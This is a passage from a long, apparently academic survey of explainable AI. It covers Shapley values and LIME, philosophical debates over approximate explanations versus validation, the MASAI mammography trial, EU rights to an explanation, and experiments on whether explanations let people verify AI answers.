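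φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ],

where *S* runs over all the sets of features that leave out feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. First, the scores and the baseline add up to the model's output. Second, a feature that is absent from the input scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three properties, and in the example LIME's estimate for the full email is 0.85, not 0.90. With different weights, which force an exact fit for the full and the empty input, LIME's procedure produces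 the Shapley values.

The theorem determines how to divide the credit, provided that dividing it makes sense. In the example, "free" adds 0.20 by itself and "prize" adds 0.10, while the remaining 0.50 appears only when the two words occur together. Shapley values give each word half of that 0.50. A list with one score per word cannot show that the filter reacts mainly to the combination.

SHAP also needs a way to leave a feature out, and a loan model can't run if the applicant's income is missing. SHAP therefore averages the model's output over the incomes the applicant might have had, given the features already added. A common shortcut treats the features as independent of each other, so the software may run the model on a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Exact calculation is also slow because 30 features have more than a billion combinations, so the software usually has to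 estimate the values from a sample.

### The charge of rationalisation

Critics object that such explanations are rationalisations, meaning reasons made up afterwards that need not be the model's own. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher (2022) quotes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, called them "fool's gold" because they leave people with a false impression of understanding. Fleisher, a philosopher, restates the objection as an argument with three premises:

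- The explanation is a model that computes something different from the black box.
- Its outputs do not always match those of the black box.
- A model with both of these defects probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. As Rudin pointed out, an explanation that did not differ from the black box in these ways would make the black box unnecessary. Fleisher rejects the third premise because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same two defects.

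An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model. For example, physics students calculate how a block slides down a frictionless plane, although no such plane exists. Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which connects the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas (*R* is a constant). The law falsely assumes that the molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another, but a student who learns it still understands something new about gases.

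According to Fleisher, the falsehoods in a LIME explanation help in the same ways. They make the explanation simple enough to grasp and mark what doesn't matter. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that made little difference. Other idealisations isolate one pattern from many. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would obscure the long-term benefit of sharing food. LIME similarly ignores large changes to the input, which suits a loan applicant who could raise her income a little but can't change her whole financial history.

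Fleisher also requires an explanation to predict the black box's behaviour well, because anyone can invent a model that is simple and false. Fleisher grants that explanation methods often disagree with each other and that good uses of them may be rare at present. The argument is enough to rebut critics who reject explanations just for being approximate, but it doesn't show that any particular LIME chart is a good explanation.

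### Páez on maps and oracles

Páez goes further and argues that approximate models are the best way to understand a black box. Philosophers of science traditionally require an explanation to be true. Páez argued in 2019 that nobody can meet this requirement for a deep neural network, because nobody can trace a decision through its millions of interdependent values. That now looks too strong, because researchers have since traced some circuits, but they are still far from a complete account of any large model.

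Páez therefore proposes aiming for understanding, which tolerates some falsehood. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels, and these distortions help passengers find their way. The map must still show the right lines, stations and connections. Similarly, an engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false. Páez borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such models "true enough" for a purpose.

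Páez recommends approximating a black box with a surrogate model, such as a decision tree that imitates it over a known range of inputs. Someone who studies the tree can see how its parts depend on each other and work out what would happen in a new case. Páez has a low opinion of LIME because it gives only "functional understanding", which covers just the relation between inputs and outputs. Páez compares settling for functional understanding to trusting an oracle. A user can change an input and watch the output, but a few such trials are weak grounds for a general conclusion.

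Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote Páez in support of post-hoc explanations but value functional understanding more highly. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. They argue that a doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its output. They also point out that people rely on human experts, whose stated reasons often don't match the process that led to their judgement.

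The comparison with experts shows that people tolerate unfaithful explanations, but it doesn't show that they should. The experiment is better support, because people who want to know the mechanism also say that understanding a model means being able to predict what it will do. Both sides can therefore accept prediction as a test, but they differ on which inputs the predictions must cover. LIME is meant to work only for inputs close to the original, whereas a full account of the mechanism should cover inputs unlike any that people have tried.

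### Learning about the world from a model

Scientists sometimes explain a model to learn about whatever it predicts, such as a disease. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that approximate explanations can help justify scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test them against other evidence. Under this standard, which Oh calls bounded factivity, a claim need only be true within limits that its users acknowledge. Oh also wants what the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig called awareness of departure, which means knowing where and how an explanation differs from the truth.

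Oh's example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained neural networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin. Post-hoc explanations indicated that the best network relied instead on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also led the team to examine how close fat cells were to the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. They measured the distances and, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes.

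Most of the evidence here comes from the measurements, which would be just as good if the explanations had been unfaithful to the network, or if someone had thought of fat cells without using the explanations at all. The explanations contributed a good idea of what to measure. The measurements establish only an association, and it is a further hypothesis that nearby fat cells harm the islets. Oh acknowledges that the defence relies on this one study and offers no measurable criteria for when an explanation's limits are tight enough.

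Two years later Oh took a narrower position in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026). Oh and Jin argue that even if a model predicted perfectly and the explanation were perfectly faithful to it, scientists couldn't conclude that the world works the way the model does. Accuracy shows that the outputs match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model gets its answers in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

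The pneumonia records from the previous section illustrate this. A faithful explanation of an accurate model would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world only together with outside evidence, such as established theory or new experiments. They apply the same limit to accounts of a network's circuits, so replacing LIME with a better description of the mechanism would not remove that limit.

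### Knowing where the approximation fails

The comparison with science has a weak point, because scientists usually know when an idealisation becomes inaccurate. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the size and attraction of the molecules. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25% higher than the van der Waals equation does. A physicist can work this out in advance and decide whether the simpler law is accurate enough.

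Someone looking at a LIME chart usually can't do anything similar. The scores 0.55 and 0.45 don't show that the filter reacts mainly to the two words together. They also depend on the weights, which the chart doesn't show. If all four versions of the email had counted equally, the scores would have been 0.45 and 0.35. Some behaviour doesn't fit the format at all. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

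Chance also affects the result, since LIME makes its altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this randomness because it gives distant copies little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, arguing that users should not overlook the uncertainty from sampling.

This is a particular problem for Fleisher's point about marking what doesn't matter. Physicists know that molecules attract each other, so they can't be misled when the ideal gas law sets that attraction to zero. A user who sees a greyed-out patch has no such background knowledge and will probably believe the patch was irrelevant. Fleisher discusses a related difference. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law from a more accurate one by setting some terms to zero, but LIME's linear model can't be derived from the network this way. Fleisher replies that scientists accept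 other idealisations that lack such a derivation. That is a fair defence of calling LIME's model an idealisation, but the derivation is also what lets physicists calculate the gas law's error.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) examines the analogy method by method. Like Fleisher, Sullivan holds that science has never demanded strict truth. But Sullivan finds "idealization failure" in leading feature-importance methods and in counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the output. Sullivan suggests ways to repair these failures.

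Defenders can also ask for more information with the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate how well its linear model matches the black box on the altered copies and show the user the result. Anyone who saw the last column of the spam table would know not to rely on the linear model's estimate for an empty email. A single overall score would help less, because it would not show which inputs the linear model gets wrong. The altered copies may also be quite unlike the inputs the black box receives in practice.

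A better reply is that black boxes are much easier to experiment on than gases or bats. The LIME chart implies that deleting "prize" will lower the filter's output by 0.45. Anyone with access to the filter can delete the word, see the output fall by 0.60, and conclude that the chart leaves something out. Oh makes a similar point when comparing AI with human experts, whose minds nobody can examine as systematically.

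*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) makes this kind of checking a requirement. It proposes that a surrogate must reproduce the black box's output on every observation available so far, whereas ordinary surrogates may get some wrong. The paper does not claim that such a surrogate shows the black box's true reasoning, or guarantee that it will match the black box on cases nobody has observed. Users would then know exactly what supports the explanation. But an unfaithful surrogate, such as the cloudy-patch rule for X-rays, could still pass this test at one hospital and fail at the next.

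Páez asks that approximate models be "absolutely transparent about their limitations", and cites a warning by Mittelstadt and colleagues that an approximation can mislead people who don't understand its limits. This demand is easier to meet when the explanation goes to a developer, who can look at the errors, change the weights and query the model again within minutes. A loan applicant who gets a letter giving two reasons can't do any of this and has to rely on someone at the bank to have done it.

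## The case for validating the model without explaining it

Some philosophers and medical researchers want society to treat AI models the way it treats prescription drugs. A patient doesn't need to know how a drug works, because regulators required trials before any doctor could prescribe it. A loan applicant who relies on the bank to have checked its model is in much the same position. These philosophers and researchers think only evidence about results can show that a model is reliable. In their view, explanations for users add little to this evidence and can do harm by making people overconfident.

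### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for over half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew on such medicines to argue that doctors should not give up accuracy to get an explainable AI model when they don't understand the causes of a disease well (recounted in Buijsman, *Accuracy is not all you need!*, 2026). A less accurate model would miss more illnesses and send more people for unnecessary tests.

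Medical history also shows that a convincing mechanism can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

London argues that the pneumonia model's low-risk rating for patients with asthma was a correct forecast under the hospitals' usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. London therefore wants regulators to approve a model only for the specific decisions on which someone has tested it, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. A trial of sending low-risk patients home would have exposed the problem, but some patients with asthma might have died in it. The doctors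 who read the additive model found the problem without endangering anyone.

The comparison with medicines is also weaker because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a developer can change a model after its trial. A model that passed its tests in one hospital may also fail in another.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) sets out both sides of the debate for intensive care. In support of London's view, it points out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and that intuition plays a part in decisions such as whom to admit. It also describes a commercial program that predicts drops in blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pulse wave. The program's developers selected the variables from millions of candidates, and the result has no simple physiological explanation. The paper cites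 a study in which members of the public put accuracy first in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanations more in criminal justice.

### Krishnan on what people really need

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes the widespread belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem". Krishnan treats interpretability as a means and asks what people want it for. Buijsman describes three of these purposes and Krishnan's reply to each.

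One purpose of interpretability is to justify believing a model's output. Krishnan argues that a good enough track record justifies that belief, much as people can believe a thermometer without knowing how it works.

Another purpose of interpretability is to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that this requires only the model's outputs for different groups. For example, if a bank's model refuses loans to 30% of the women who would have repaid them but only 10% of the men who would have, the counts reveal the disparity. Engineers can also reduce a disparity like this without making the model interpretable.

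The last purpose is to reconcile a person's judgement with the model's when they disagree. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the model considered. This would sometimes help, since a doctor who knows that a model never received the latest blood test has good reason to prefer her own diagnosis. But if the model did receive the test, she can't tell whether the result affected its prediction. Buijsman doubts the suggestion because, in experiments, people used a model little or no better after seeing scores for its features.

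### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a good record is enough to justify trusting a model. They first argue that explanations can't justify that trust. Suppose a hospital buys a second program that displays the workings of its diagnostic model as a heat map or decision tree. The doctors have no more insight into the second program than into the first, and the second may leave out variables that matter. They would need evidence that the second program is reliable before trusting its display, and they could have asked for such evidence about the diagnostic model in the first place.

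Their alternative comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Computational reliabilism applies this to algorithms. In their example, a program called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a particular dose is right if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that it does:

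- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that the results don't come from a quirk of the model, such as a poor simplification.
- The program and the methods behind it have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

The last item makes the theory more demanding than an accuracy test. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to crime. But experts can raise this objection only if they know what the program relies on. In this example, they can tell from the input. X-rays are a reasonable input, so no radiologist would have objected to the classifier from hospital A before someone noticed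 the tag.

Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They introduce computational reliabilism as a theory that doesn't require it, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability and leave the details for another occasion. They also accept that reliability depends on where a system is used, noting that the cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it may prevent a medical model from working in new settings, or prevent doctors and models from making good decisions together.

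Durán and Jongsma also limit their conclusion to belief. A model's reliability justifies believing its output but is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, even though both groups believe the model and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) "still see reasons for fear" in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, which discusses this gap between believing and acting.

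### False hope and the faithful-or-understandable dilemma

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned that explainable AI offers medicine a false hope. Part of their argument, as Afroogh and colleagues report it, is that a heat map shows which region mattered but leaves the doctor to work out why. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have found important. If the bright region covers part of a lung, a doctor may conclude that the model detected a cloudy patch there, when it may have responded to the edge of a rib. The three also object that explanations come without guarantees of performance and that researchers rarely test them properly.

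Ghassemi also co-wrote *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 position paper by Afroogh and 48 colleagues, which extends the criticism beyond medicine. It objects to post-hoc explanations meant to win or adjust users' trust, but not to inherently interpretable models. Its central claim is that no explanation of a large network can be both faithful and understandable to users. An explanation that captures everything the network does is too complicated for them to follow, and one they can follow leaves out or distorts too much to be faithful.

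The invented X-ray classifier seems to be a counterexample, since "tag means pneumonia" is short, clear and exactly right. Afroogh and colleagues would reply that a model with such an explanation isn't a black box, because they define a black box as a model for which nobody has a complete and faithful explanation that people can follow. But this makes the dilemma true by definition, so it can't show how many real networks have a simple explanation that nobody has found yet. Their definition also treats faithfulness as all or nothing, although a partial explanation can be accurate about the one thing a user needs to know.

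Afroogh and colleagues also present the problem as a logical paradox about a black box, *M*₁, and the surrogate that explains it, *M*₂. If *M*₂ is complete and faithful, it makes itself unnecessary, as Rudin argued. If *M*₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, its relation to *M*₁ is unclear, so people need another model, *M*₃, to explain that relation, then *M*₄, and so on forever. This regress is unconvincing, because passengers use Páez's subway map without a second map to explain its distortions, and people can compare the outputs of *M*₁ and *M*₂ directly.

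The positive case rests on the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). People have used it safely for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how. But an overdose can destroy the liver, and doctors have an antidote because researchers worked out how the drug does this damage. Trials at normal doses would not have led them to it. Knowing the mechanism was most useful when people took the drug outside the conditions of the trials.

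Afroogh and colleagues would replace explanations with certification by communities of experts. Each field would have standard tests and a review panel with its own criteria. A certificate would record how a system performed under controlled conditions, and audits would then track its accuracy in different settings. Ordinary users would rely on the system because they trust the professionals who approved it, as patients trust a pharmacist. For AI agents, which choose their own tools and steps, Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs and rules that software enforces while the agent runs. They reject a compromise in which experts would also approve the explanations, because they think this would produce "expert-endorsed misinformation".

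The proposal uses "verification" for two different jobs. One is certifying a system, which is validating a model. The other is having experts verify outputs before others rely on them, which is checking predictions. A doctor can't tell from a certificate whether today's output is wrong. To find out, she has to work out the answer independently or get something from the system that she can check.

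Afroogh and colleagues separate the practical question of whether a system performs well from the scientific question of how it works, and they support research on both. In what they call "model-centered interpretability", developers would keep using LIME, SHAP and the study of circuits to find bugs, detect harmful requests and steer a model's behaviour. But they object to presenting the results to users as the reasons for a decision. They also admit that certification has risks: experts have biases, panels could cause delays, powerful interests could capture the panels, and people without access to certified experts could lose out.

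### A trial of AI in breast cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of strong validation. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the country's screening programme, and the trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of this work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and later excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

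The AI scored each mammogram in its group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the sizes of the two groups.

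| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than the standard rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported screening passed because even the upper end of that range is below 20%. The result does not establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, since a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41).

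The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but sensitivity goes up when screening catches more cancers, even if just as many appear between rounds. Screening caught about 340 cancers with AI and about 260 without, calculated backwards from the figures. This fits the 29% rise in detection found in earlier results. According to Femtech Insider, the AI's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, highlights that rise along with a 44% reduction in reading work. Some of the additional cancers may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and it isn't possible to tell from these figures how many.

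Still, this is much better evidence than an accuracy score on stored images. The trial compared AI with normal practice on real patients, and the team waited to see who developed cancer. Nobody had to explain the network to get the result. But the trial tested radiologists together with the AI, which gave them marked spots as well as a score. A radiologist can judge a marked spot for herself. Since no group used the AI without the marks, the trial can't show whether they helped.

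How far the result extends also depends on the radiologists' role. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but does not apply that judgment to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### The right to an explanation

The main moral objection to relying on validation alone comes from the people a model turns down. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 loan applicants and is right about 950 of them. One applicant believes she is among the other 50. The model's record is a reason for the bank to doubt her, but she can't dispute the grounds for her own refusal because the record doesn't show them.

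Whether she needs an explanation of the model depends on what went wrong. If the bank has recorded someone else's unpaid bill under her name, she can discover this from the data alone. But the data may be correct, and the model may have treated her year of parental leave as unemployment. Buijsman argues that she has to know about such reasoning before she can contest it. The bank will also keep repeating such mistakes if nobody can find them, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want explanations.

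Other philosophers think the applicant is owed reasons regardless of how giving them affects results. Buijsman cites Kate Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanations on informed self-advocacy, meaning that people should be able to find their way through a system of rules and hold someone to account for unfair treatment. On this view, the applicant's ability to speak up for herself would matter even if the same people got loans.

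Laws in several places support her. American lenders must give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its non-binding introduction.

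The EU Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests.

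Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and a postponement could limit what the article covers until those rules apply.

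Defenders of validation can accept these rights without changing their view of reliability, because the applicant wants reasons in order to contest a decision, not to measure how often the model is right. One proposal is to publish a system's purpose, performance and biases. Buijsman replies that this helps people object to the system as a whole but not to a single decision.

Buijsman proposes that someone must be able to explain the decision, though not necessarily the model. For instance, a loan officer could use an opaque program to find missing documents and then decide by criteria that she can state. Buijsman advises against systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, with a person there only to check it. This would count against most credit scoring, however accurate. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite the difficulty of overseeing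 and correcting it, the only remaining objections are about fair procedure.

The court's ruling leaves more room for black-box models. A bank can rerun the model with an additional 200 euros of monthly income to see whether the result would have changed, without knowing anything about how the model works. But the answer has to be true of the model the bank used. If the bank gives the applicant a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal, she will spend her appeal arguing against the wrong thing.

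## The case for explanations that let people check the answer

The loan applicant needs a reason that is true of the bank's model because she wants to contest what the model did. But someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer may not care how the model reached it, as long as the explanation helps show whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the model's recommendation.

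The theory covers only decisions about single cases, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Fok and Weld accept that explanations of a model's reasoning may help engineers debug it, auditors inspect it or scientists learn from it. The theory also sets a high standard for helping. The person and AI together must do better than either alone, which is called complementary performance.

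Within those limits, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness mostly irrelevant. Suppose one program guesses the exit of a maze and another draws a route to it. The route is an unfaithful explanation because it played no part in choosing the exit, but anyone can follow it and see whether it leads out. A printout of every weight in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it to tell whether a prediction is right.

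### Finding a route and following one

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the AI or solve the maze herself, and neither choice makes the two together do better than the stronger one alone. If the AI highlights the route, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She then has to solve a maze herself only when the highlighted route fails.

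The AI doesn't even have to be good at the task. Fok and Weld imagine sorting pictures into 1,000 categories, with a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she accepts that 10% and works out the other 90% herself. Provided she is as accurate on those pictures as on the rest, the pair is right in

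0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

of cases, which is slightly better than she would do alone.

Fok and Weld compare the highlighted route through the maze to a certificate in the theory of computation. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check but probably very slow to find. One such problem is to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that no two linked dots match. A network of 50 dots has 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, more than 10²³, but someone who receives a finished colouring, the certificate, only has to look at each link once to check it. The parallel is loose, because a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly, but in both cases finding an answer takes a person much more work than checking one.

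This kind of check often works for only one of the two answers. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, the maze may still have another route that doesn't, so a bad explanation does not show that "yes" was the wrong answer. A highlighted route also can't support the answer "no", but in a flat maze, an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit would. For the colouring problem, nobody knows a comparably short way to show in general that no colouring exists.

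A small change to the question can leave the person unable to use the explanation to check the answer. Suppose the AI has to say which of three exits is closest to the start, and it highlights a route to one of them. The person can see that the route is legal but not whether the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld expect this explanation to fail, but they expect one that shows the shortest route to each exit to succeed. Even then, the person would have to trust that each route is the shortest to its exit.

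Fok and Weld also expect a partial explanation, such as a highlight that covers 90% of a route, to help if it makes checking easy enough. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes a related experiment in which 264 people looked for shortest paths in networks. They received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But the researchers had designed them to make people think harder, so the benefit may not have come from easier checking.

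### A table of 29 results

Most explanations do not let people check the answer the way a highlighted route does, even when they look similar. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. The highlight may faithfully show what influenced the model, but it gives no evidence about the parts of the review that the model neglected.

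An explanation can also show that a model relied on something irrelevant, such as a mark outside the lungs on a CT scan. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps with a single decision. A model often makes mistakes for reasons that look sensible, and it can be right for a bad reason, as the X-ray classifier from hospital A usually was. A person who notices the bad reason still has to work out the answer from scratch.

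To support the theory, Fok and Weld compiled 29 entries from studies of people who made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. Some papers have two entries because they covered two tasks.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (5 entries) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No (24 entries) | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear entries, the person and AI together did perform better than either alone, but they also did so when the AI gave only its answer and a confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing.

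A split this perfect is unlikely to arise by chance. Someone who picked five of the 29 entries at random would get exactly the five clear successes about once in 119,000 attempts. But that calculation is meaningful only if Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification without regard to the results. Their table doesn't show how they assigned the ticks and crosses, and some of the labels look debatable. For example, two entries used written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts. The interactive rationale got a tick for verification and the other got a cross, which matches how the two studies turned out. For a more convincing test, people who don't know the results could label the explanations.

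At least one study outside the table does not fit the theory well. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, feature-based explanations increased overreliance, as Fok and Weld would expect, but example-based explanations helped people achieve complementary performance. A similar example does not prove that an answer is right, and an earlier study that explained image labels by showing the most similar pictures has a cross in the table.

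Fok and Weld could reply that verification is a matter of degree and that examples provide some of it. That reply risks making their theory true by definition. A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if the person accepts the AI's right answers more readily than its wrong ones, so any explanation that produces this result must have helped the person tell them apart in some way. The theory can be tested only if researchers can judge in advance, from the task and the explanation, how easy the check will be. Fok and Weld admit that their idea may look self-evident, but point out that most research on explanations has pursued readability or faithfulness instead.

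### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the five successes. In five online experiments with 731 people, participants had to find the one correct exit from a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, the route it highlighted went through a wall.

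The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the chance of a mistake. In the first experiment, 340 people saw the suggestion either alone or with a highlighted route. The highlight made no clear difference to overreliance in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes. In 50 × 50 mazes, which take a lot of work to solve, it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy.

The format of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right, up..."), people followed wrong suggestions more often than with highlights, and about as often as with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong exit. But software that can colour the illegal part of a route has already detected the error and could simply reject the route, which makes this result less impressive.

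As expected, overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get a highlighted route. They gave up about 17 more credits for it in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for it than for a route described in words.

These results support the idea that people check answers when checking is easy and worth the effort. They are weaker evidence for complementary performance, although Fok and Weld count them as such in their table. Vasconcelos and colleagues report an increase in accuracy over people who saw only the AI's suggestion, but showing complementary performance requires comparing the results with those of people alone and the AI alone.

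The mazes also suit the theory unusually well, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried to show similar effects with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the AI highlighted the text containing its answer. They stopped early because the effects did not appear large, and they did not report the figures. They suspect that skimming five paragraphs was hardly more work than reading one.

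Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Explanations that listed the features behind a prediction reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The two results may be compatible, because anyone can see a line cross a wall in a maze of any size, while a list of features reveals a mistake only to someone who already knows how those features bear on the answer.

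### Checking claims against evidence

Outside puzzles, a document is often the nearest thing to a highlighted route. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to use an AI system for fact-checking. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the system gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. With one click, people could open two documents the system had used. One of the documents about windmills explained that a turbine on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

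The system's verdict was wrong for half the claims. People had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third read no explanation.

| | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
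| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| All groups | 73.4% | 35.7% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People's use of the documents was more striking, with 64% opening both for every claim and only three people never opening any. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, 10 to 28% clicked. In the group without explanations, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. Some people apparently treated a written explanation as a substitute for part of the evidence.

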